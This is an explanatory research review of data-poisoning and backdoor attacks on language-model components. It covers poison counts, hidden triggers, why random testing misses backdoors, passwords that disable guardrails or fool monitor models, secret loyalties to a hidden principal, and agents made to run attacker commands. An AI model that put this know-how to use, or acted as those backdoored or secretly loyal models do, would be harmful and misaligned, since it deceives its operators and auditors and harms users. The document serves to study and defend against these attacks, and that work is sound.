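# Data poisoning that makes AI components accept an attacker's requests

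## How training data shapes what an AI component accepts

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) date its first use against deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which a poisoned image classifier misread stop signs. They also found 65 papers on poisoning large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

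Many language models now work as AI components, which are trained models that each do one job inside a larger system, such as answering customers, approving claims, ranking job applications or running commands on a computer. Much of this work consists of accepting or refusing requests. Accepting a request here means carrying it out, approving it or favouring it. Someone who can change the training data can try to change which requests the component accepts, either in general or only when a request carries a particular signal.

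### Learning to accept and to refuse

Which requests a language model accepts depends on its numerical parameters, often billions of them, rather than on a list written by a programmer. Training adjusts these parameters in stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes text collected mostly from the web and, at each position, assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce −log p for the token that actually came next. After trillions of these steps, the model is good at continuing text but does nothing else. Given a harmful request, it produces whatever the training text makes likely, such as an answer, a forum quarrel or another question. The training text also contains refusals, but nothing has made refusing the model's regular response.

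All training after pretraining is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers use a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with the replies they want, some of which are refusals. Training on human preferences usually follows. Workers compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, commonly so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards replies with higher scores. Refusals of dangerous requests become more common if workers regularly prefer them, and refusals of harmless questions become rarer if workers mark them down. Developers want both effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports progress in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding needless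 refusals.

A model learns most of what it can do before it learns when to decline. Anthropic's system card for its Claude models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards, which testers use to measure what the model is capable of. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, so the two kinds of learning are not fully separate. Deployed products add further safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters but differ in the safeguards around them. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into permitted and blocked while the system runs. These classifiers are also AI components, trained on data that somebody supplied.

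### Who supplies the data

Developers publish summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act, and these give a rough list of suppliers. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Each model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

| Supplier | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
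|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages) and sets from other public repositories | Common Crawl and sets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| The developer's own web crawler | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Partners and data companies | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed |
| Users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or allow the use |
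| Staff and hired people | Vendors and experienced professionals | Employees using internal model versions |
| Other AI models | Earlier GPT models, plus specialised internal and third-party models | Language, speech and vision models, some unreleased |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with the most advanced models, sorts attackers by the training stage they can reach. Outsiders can reach pretraining text, because anyone can publish a web page or code repository that a crawler may later collect. But they have little control over the result, since their text may fail a filter, never enter the training set, or have an effect they didn't intend. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so altering it usually takes an insider, with the exception of user feedback, which outsiders supply. An insider can also study the filters, and Banerjee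 and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text.

This division fits the largest developers, the subject of their study, better than it fits others. Even at the largest developers, "insider" has to include vendors, contractors, the crowd workers whom Anthropic engages through data-work platforms, and other companies' models. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model may well use a downloaded dataset too, in which case its post-training data can be as open to strangers as the web is. Hugging Face, the main public repository for both models and datasets, hosts over 100,000 datasets by Fendley and colleagues' count.

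### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. It uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Researchers have often used "poisoning" for both. Fendley and colleagues ask them to distinguish the two, because a person who runs the training can change the procedure, while a person who only contributes data depends on a procedure that someone else chose.

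Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour on all inputs. A claims model might become too lenient with everyone, for example, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting this. A backdoor is harder to detect because it is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An input without the trigger is called a clean input. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes an attacker who wants a model to act as usual in most cases but differently on a trigger that only the attacker knows.

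A model learns a backdoor for the same reason it learns any other pattern. If acceptance reliably follows a signal in the training data, parameters that capture this pattern predict the data better, so training moves towards them. Clean examples do little to correct the rule because none of them contain the signal.

A trigger can be a concept, such as a topic or a style of writing, rather than a fixed piece of text. Fendley and colleagues give such triggers their own category. NIST writes that, among attacks on predictive models, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. Fendley and colleagues describe exceptions to the need to control the input, in which the trigger already turns up in other people's requests. Those people will set off the backdoor without knowing it, though they may also report its effects.

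The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of triggered tests, and each s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Fendley and colleagues also allow values in between, for behaviour that comes in degrees. They pair the attack success rate with the model's performance on clean inputs, the share of training data the attacker altered, and persistence, which is the same rate measured again after further training or a defence.

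A high rate of a behaviour on triggered inputs is hard to interpret without its rate on clean inputs, since a model that already complies with half of all harmful requests will comply with many triggered ones even if the trigger has no effect. The reported rate also depends on how successes are counted. A behaviour with a 10% chance on each attempt appears at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, so counting any success in ten gives a much higher rate than counting single attempts.

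### An invented example: the refund desk

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses a model to approve or refuse refund requests, and fine-tunes it on an archive of past requests and staff decisions on them. A contractor with access to the archive alters some of the records. The trained model then approves any request that carries a certain signal, however weak the claim, and handles all other requests as it would have without the alterations.

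Before switching the model on, the shop tests it on 1,000 requests drawn at random. Suppose that one request in 100,000 carries the trigger. The chance that the test includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of such tests there is nothing to find, and the backdoored model scores exactly as well as an honest one. For a 95% chance of including a single triggered request, the shop would need about 300,000 random requests.

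A good result should therefore barely change the shop's opinion. Suppose the manager initially saw a 10% chance of a backdoor, and the testers would recognise any wrongful approval they saw. After a faultless test, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9), or 9.9%, where 0.99 is the probability that a backdoored component passes the test. Real testers would learn even less, because one wrongful approval among 1,000 decisions looks like an ordinary mistake.

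Even one in 100,000 may overstate the share of the shop's past requests that contain a trigger. If only the contractor knows the signal and has not yet used it, none of them do, and a random sample will never include one. Once the model is in service, the contractor can send as many triggered requests as he likes. The model can have an attack success rate of 95% and still get an excellent test score, because the attack success rate is measured only on triggered requests and the test includes almost none.

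### Prompt injection and swapped models

The contractor could also have gotten the refund by writing text into his request that the model would treat as an instruction to approve it. This is prompt injection, which acts on a model through its input while the model is in use. The text may also be in a web page or document that the component reads. NIST's classification of attacks on generative AI lists direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection separately from poisoning. Injection doesn't change the model's parameters, and its effect ends when the text is removed from the input.

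Backdoor triggers and injected instructions both appear in the input, so they are easy to confuse in a log of past requests. One way to tell them apart is to give the same input to a model that was not trained on the poisoned data. An injected instruction may well work on that model too, because it exploits a general tendency to follow instructions. A trigger should have no effect, because a model learns to respond to it only from the poisoned data.

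The attacker could instead have trained a malicious model at home and put it on the shop's server in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and recommend using checksums to detect it. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the number. If the shop records the checksum of the model it trained and compares it before each use, it will notice the substitution. This check does not detect a poisoned model, because the shop trained that model itself and recorded its checksum.

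Swapping may be the easier attack. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that leading AI companies probably do not yet reliably prevent it. The note treats swapping as an information security problem that better training methods cannot solve.

### Answering, scoring and executing

Experiments on poisoned acceptance test different jobs, and a success in one is not the same event as a success in another.

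A chat model accepts when it answers a request it should refuse. To count successes, someone has to judge whether the reply complied, since a model may start by agreeing and then give no useful answer. The damage depends on what the answer contains and what a person does with it.

Components that judge or rank submissions, such as essays, job applications, products, or another model's outputs, accept a submission by giving it a high score. They may never refuse anything outright. When the trigger is present, a poisoned component scores a submission higher than it deserves, and the experimenter compares that score with the one the same submission gets without the trigger. A one-point rise can be harmless or decisive, depending on the threshold and the competing submissions. If the component is a reward model, its mistakes also pass to the next model, which is trained to get high scores from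 it.

An agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, accepts an attacker's request by executing a command, which can take effect before anyone reads it. In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The poison can also enter earlier, in the pretraining text, as it did for the command-line agents described in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. It matters whether experiments on agents counted commands that the model wrote or commands that a machine ran, because permissions, a sandbox or a human reviewer may stop a written command from running.

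### Obedience, fixed actions and hidden loyalty

The refund backdoor can only make the model approve refunds. Whoever altered the archive chose that response in advance, and the trigger just activates it.

Forethought describes a broader category of attack, in which a password removes all of a model's safety guardrails so that the model complies with whatever instructions follow. The category also includes inputs that get past any separate classifiers guarding the system. The attacker doesn't have to decide during training what to ask for. At the refund desk, someone with the password could get a refund approved, then ask for other customers' addresses, then for anything else within the component's reach. Forethought considers this the easiest of the attacks it describes to carry out and much less worrying than a hidden loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against. It adds that an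 insider could use the password on the models that monitor for an attack.

Its other two categories are secret loyalties, one activated by a password and one always active. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. "Loyalty" refers only to this behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. A model that obeys anyone with the right password does not meet the definition, because it does not serve a specific actor. A secretly loyal model that handles a shop's refunds might favour one supplier's customers in doubtful cases. If the shop later let it choose suppliers, it might favour the same company, even though no training example had mentioned purchasing.

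*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two threats by what the attacker specifies, which is a behaviour in a standard backdoor and a goal in a secret loyalty, where the model chooses actions that serve the goal in each situation. Banerjee and Aarne instead attribute the difference to the model's strength. They say the same poisoned data could produce a simple bias in a weak model and a lasting, adaptive loyalty in a strong one. They judged that models at the time could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, but expected that this might change soon.

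There are intermediate cases. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses two scales, one for the breadth of the conditions that activate the loyalty and one for how freely the model chooses its actions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models near the narrow end of the first scale. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), to encourage users to take extreme harmful actions that favour a particular politician. The models did so only under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants.

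There is disagreement about how much poisoned data it would take to train a broad loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that it would take considerably more than a simple backdoor, for which 250 documents were enough in one set of experiments, because the goal has to carry over to situations absent from the training data. A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that large models already contain detailed knowledge of governments and companies, and of how a person secretly working for one would act, so the attacker only has to connect that knowledge to a cue. The post's author agreed that models have this knowledge but maintained that the hard part is training a stable disposition to act on it. Lamerton and Roger's models don't resolve the disagreement, because their conditions were narrow by design. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*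 lists as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act and what to do.

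## Chat models poisoned to comply with requests they would refuse

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, arrived at the figure of 250 documents by training 72 language models from scratch. Anthropic, which took part, called the study the largest poisoning investigation to date. Those 72 models learned to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, and none learned to accept a harmful request, so the figure doesn't measure how many documents compliance would require. The team tested compliance separately by fine-tuning two existing chat models.

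### The pretraining experiment

The 72 models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. This "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the text, and used three random seeds for each setup, which gave 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

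The attacker in this experiment could add documents to the pretraining text and do nothing else. To measure the effect, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was then visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

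In Anthropic's charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models respond normally to the trigger until they have trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then their triggered output quickly becomes incoherent.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is abnormal at any stage of training, so they could measure it throughout the run. A model fresh from pretraining does not yet regularly refuse harmful requests, so they would have had to put every model through safety training before testing whether a backdoor made it comply. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence about compliance with harmful requests. Anthropic adds that, in earlier work, getting past safety guardrails had proved harder than causing gibberish.

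### Count and percentage

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The new result suggested that the number of poisoned documents matters and the share does not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

As a share of all training tokens, this is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% for the 13-billion model, and

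420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035% for the 600-million model.

The share was about 22 times smaller in the large model, and the attack still worked. If success had depended on the share, the large model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the small one. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, it would have needed about 155,000.

If a model were trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% of that text would be about six million documents of this length. It is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale, because the largest run in the experiment used about a fortieth as much text.

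The larger models had more clean text to dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al.) found this for harmful behaviour across 24 models, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 15 poisoned examples were enough for a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one needed 23. The number of poisoned examples needed could therefore stay constant across model sizes because these two effects cancel. The runs with half and double the data help separate the effects, since they change the amount of clean text but not the model size, and the number needed barely changed.

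Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment that took less compute and more clearly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. They resumed pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares reached similar attack success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The main exception was that the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step.

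Some kinds of damage depend on the share of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned samples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted pretraining text lowers a model's general quality on clean text, with no backdoor involved. They found that the relative rise in perplexity roughly follows C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Adding clean data reduces this kind of harm, but it doesn't weaken a backdoor in the same way, because clean text rarely contains the trigger.

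Anthropic argues that the low count matters less than it might seem, because attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their text into a training set, and less by how many examples they could write.

### Fine-tuning chat models to comply

In the compliance experiments, the attacker could alter part of a fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues suggest that a contractor who supplies such data might be able to do this, but they note that researchers have not studied how practical it is as closely as they have studied the poisoning of web text.

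The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The clean part of each training set contained harmless instructions with normal answers and harmful questions with refusals. The poisoned part contained harmful questions with a trigger, paired with harmful answers. GPT-4o judged whether the fine-tuned model complied or refused when given questions that were not in its training data. The researchers reported three measures, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs all three to be high.

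| Measure | Test input | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | A harmful request with the trigger | The model complies |
| Near-trigger accuracy | A harmful request with a similar but different signal | The model refuses |
| Clean accuracy | A harmful request with no such signal | The model refuses |

Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. If it is low, people may set off the backdoor by accident, and a tester is more likely to find the backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

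The paper gives full figures for one model, whose training set had 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused 93% of those that contained a near-trigger. It refused all harmful requests that contained neither, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary safety test.

The poisoned model also looked more cautious than the original on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused 39% of them, compared with 6% for the original and 29% for a copy fine-tuned without poison. The test had only 100 questions, but the results show that a rise in needless refusals does not mean a model is safe. General ability did not indicate safety either. On an easy science test, the original scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and the clean fine-tuned copy 50%, so fine-tuning itself lowered the scores, and it lowered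 the poisoned model's score less.

Adding clean data made little difference to the attack. The team varied the total size of the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula,

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. If the success rate is held fixed and the formula solved for b, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds

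ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / (−ln 0.86) ≈ 3.4

poisoned examples to the requirement. The formula is only a rough description. It can never exceed 86%, although the model described above reached 96%, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

They repeated the compliance experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Again the amount of clean data mattered little, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. In a separate test, in which GPT-3.5-turbo switched to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples for every size of training set. That range does not show how many examples the compliance attack needs.

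The "near-constant" finding also applies only when the training method stays the same. In the German test, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the team used a sixteenth of the original learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A developer therefore cannot assume that any number of poisoned examples below this paper's threshold is safe.

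### What further clean training removed

Backdoors can fade when a model continues training on clean data. In one version of the Llama experiment, all the poisoned examples came first in fine-tuning, followed by harmless ones. After 100,000 examples, compliance with triggered requests had fallen almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The German backdoor in Pythia also weakened during further clean pretraining, but slowly, and at different speeds in models that had all started near 100%. With only three such models, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about why the speeds differed.

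Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The team imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer in English, even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. In Pythia it fell almost to zero. This was an easy case because the experimenters knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who trains a chat model to refuse dangerous requests is in a similar position, since that training targets harmful compliance. But a shop that doesn't know its refund model is lenient towards certain requests wouldn't know what to train against.

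Later papers have sometimes overstated how well poisoning survives safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues among those who showed that pretraining poison outlasts it. In their appendix, Souly and colleagues report the opposite for their pretraining attacks, and they write that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, one that starts in the training data and survives realistic post-training. They also describe how Zhang and colleagues had earlier poisoned pretraining data to make models comply with harmful requests and found that this behaviour mostly did not persist.

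Other evidence conflicts on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured which of two named entities a model preferred. After fine-tuning, models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15% of the poison's effect, compared with about 40% at 65 million parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were better at keeping a backdoor through safety training, but they had planted theirs during fine-tuning. None of these experiments followed a compliance backdoor from web text through the full post-training of a large commercial model.

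### Poisoned replies that only agree

The poisoned examples in the Llama experiment contained harmful answers, which a filter that checks the replies has a fair chance of catching. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), the attacker could also add a small number of examples to a fine-tuning set, but each poisoned reply was a single word of agreement, and the training set contained no harmful replies for such a filter to catch.

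The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. For the two Llama models, the fine-tuning sets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The test used 100 harmful requests that the original models had refused, so any harmful answer after fine-tuning was a change from the original model's behavior. GPT-4o was again the judge.

Tan and colleagues measured how often replies began with the agreement word and how often they contained harmful content. Once a training set contained about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models began nearly every reply to a triggered request with the word. In 60 to 80% of cases, they went on to give a harmful answer, although the poisoned examples had not trained them to write one. Without the trigger, the 1-billion model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same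 for both model sizes and every training set size.

GPT-3.5-turbo agreed to triggered requests just as reliably but then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers to them was close to zero. When fine-tuned on the smaller of its two training sets, it gave harmful answers more often without the trigger, about 15% of the time.

It helps to treat compliance here as two steps:

P(harmful answer) = P(agreement) × P(harmful content, given agreement).

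The product is roughly 1 × 0.6 to 0.8 for the Llama models and roughly 1 × 0 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The poison brought the first factor to about 1 in every model, while the second depended on what the model already tended to do after agreeing.

Tan and colleagues attribute the split to stronger safety training in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they think separates permission from content. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5-turbo learned the poisoned examples more closely than the Llama models did. Those examples taught the models to write one word and end the reply, so a model that learned them perfectly would do that with or without safety training. One could test this by sending the poisoned model harmless requests with the trigger, because a model held back only by safety training should go on to answer them. In any case, GPT-3.5-turbo's safety training was not a general protection, since the same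 model gave harmful answers in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, where the poisoned replies contained such answers.

A bare "yes" from a chat product does little damage, but the same answer from a component that approves refunds or permissions may be enough to cause the harm, because another program acts on it. Tan and colleagues did not test such a component, but their result gives no reason to think that GPT-3.5-turbo would have been safer in that role.

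Screening therefore has to consider each reply together with its request, since agreeing to a dangerous request is wrong even when the reply contains nothing dangerous. Tan and colleagues also recommend looking for patterns across the training set, such as many unrelated requests with the same one-word reply. While the model is in use, a second safety check could run whenever it begins to agree to a risky request, although this takes extra computation.

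Reading the pairs has limits too. In a further experiment, the researchers removed every harmful request from the training set, so both halves of each poisoned example were harmless and no individual example would have looked wrong to a reviewer. The effect was much weaker, but with the trigger, Llama-3.2-1B still gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests, compared with about 5% without it. GPT-3.5-turbo stayed near zero. The agreement habit took about 150 poisoned examples to establish this time.

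### Tests on other models and training methods in 2026

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a compliance backdoor by poisoning reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics, science or coding problem and rewards the correct ones. Unlike earlier attacks that poisoned human feedback, theirs did not change the scoring. The attacker could add 200 problems to training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000.

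The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on poisoned mathematics data, the models gave harmful answers to 64% to 76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 11% to 26% for copies trained only on the clean problems. The two groups had nearly the same safety scores on requests without the trigger.

Guo and colleagues also trained each model on the 200 poisoned problems alone. For the smallest model, the attack's success rate was 73.5% with this training and 74.4% when about 8,000 clean mathematics problems were added, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to about 2.4%. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays roughly constant as clean data is added, though they had not tried this kind of training.

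Compliance backdoors work better in some base models than in others. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models to test detection methods, including many fine-tuned to stop refusing when a trigger appears. The table gives their strongest compliance backdoor for each base model. The last column is the rate with the trigger minus the rate without it.

| Base model | Harmful compliance with trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
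|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 11% | 27 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 13% | 9 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 1% | 63 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 23% | 59 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

Llama-3.3-70B is more than five times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained. Its backdoor was only moderately reliable, but it did not show in the test without the trigger. Gemma-3-12B looks more thoroughly compromised, at 79%, but a developer would probably reject it at once because it accepted almost half of the harmful requests without the trigger. The results show no clear relationship with model size. They also do not test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, because Hughes and colleagues poisoned a fixed 10% of the data in most of their models.

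The best replication of the constant-number finding on a newer model is *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which studies an agent and reports a much higher number. The paper assumes an attacker who publishes the model and controls all of its training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times to add an unauthorised command to its normal work under a certain condition. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

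No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success was common from about 1,000 examples. As before, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold was about fifteen times the one Tan and colleagues found for a word of agreement. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed, and had nearly identical final training losses, had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

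The amount of clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When there were fewer clean examples than poisoned ones, only 7 of 27 did, so a heavily poisoned model is easier to notice in ordinary use.

Clean data can help create a backdoor as well as hide one. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples had no effect until the researchers added clean ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them included a particular signal. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added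 100,000 ordinary lists without the signal to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the signal was present and never when it was absent.

Their explanation uses a simple regression. Let a be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task (writing lists) and b the part it attributes to the signal. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data establish only that

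a + b = 1.

Training favours small parameter changes. In the researchers' model, this leads the chat model to associate the behaviour mainly with the task, so b stays small and the signal has little effect on questions unrelated to number lists. Clean examples contain the task without the signal or the behaviour, so adding them gives a = 0 and therefore b = 1. The chat model then associates the behaviour with the signal and carries it over to other questions.

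Clarke and colleagues did not test refusals, but their closest experiment used examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, with an instruction to do so. Replacing some of these examples with clean ones, while keeping the total at 970, raised the rate of broadly harmful or hostile replies under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction did not change.

The effect is not universal, since Guo and colleagues' poisoned problems worked almost as well alone. Souly and colleagues would not have seen it in their compliance experiments, because every poisoned set also contained clean refusals. The effect does undermine the plausible safety check of training a small test model on a suspicious batch of data and accepting the batch if the model behaves well. A batch that passes could still produce a backdoor once it is part of the full training set.

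### Relevance to systems in late 2026

GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and both are far weaker than the chat models that leading developers now sell. Even the newer experiments used open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters. The developers' products go through longer post-training, and some also have separate classifiers, which none of these experiments included. Because the experiments tested only the models themselves, their success rates could be much too high for a complete product.

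The experiments also don't show how many poisoned examples it would take to compromise a frontier model. The thresholds range from about 50 examples for one-word agreement to 250 documents for gibberish and 750 or more for an unauthorised command, and they vary with the learning rate and the base model. In pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the poisoned fraction of the data made little difference. That result carries over better, so a developer cannot dismiss a few hundred bad examples just because they are a tiny fraction of the total.

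The evidence applies most directly to smaller organisations. A firm that downloads an 8-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples from a public dataset is doing almost exactly what Souly, Tan and their colleagues did. If an attacker supplied 50 of 5,000 examples, only 1% of the data would be poisoned. In the experiments with agreement-only replies, that was enough to make a Llama model of that size agree to nearly every triggered request.

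## Judges, rankers and reward models poisoned to favour a submission

Many AI components score, rank or filter what other people submit and never interact with users directly. An attacker wants such a component to give one submission a better result than it deserves. Spam filters were an early, widely used example, and they learn partly from mail that spammers write.

### Spam filters

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail, then combines the counts into a score for each new message. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed two attacks he had demonstrated in 2004 against POPFile, a Bayesian filter. In one, he added random words to spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he also tracked which messages reached the user, and after sending 10,000 messages to one person, he had found a small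 set of words that would get spam past that person's filter. Blocking remote images in the email program defeats this attack, because the sender can no longer learn which messages arrived.

People called such attacks "Bayesian poisoning", but both of these worked by finding words that the victim's filter already treated as signs of good mail, and didn't depend on changing what it had learned. Three researchers at Dalhousie University did alter training data that year, by adding common English words to the spam a filter learned from. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the filter had become stricter and rejected more good mail.

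Graham-Cumming then tested an attack that made a filter more lenient. His filter retrained itself on every message it received, and he sent it 341,700 extra junk messages. As a result, 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages got through, about one for every 3,400 junk messages sent. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed that the victim would correctly label all the attacker's mail as spam, which made it difficult to train the filter to accept spam. Under that assumption, 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, made the popular filter SpamBayes reject so much good mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. Spam would reach them only if they turned the filter off. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because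 the messages were very long. In one version, attack messages made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

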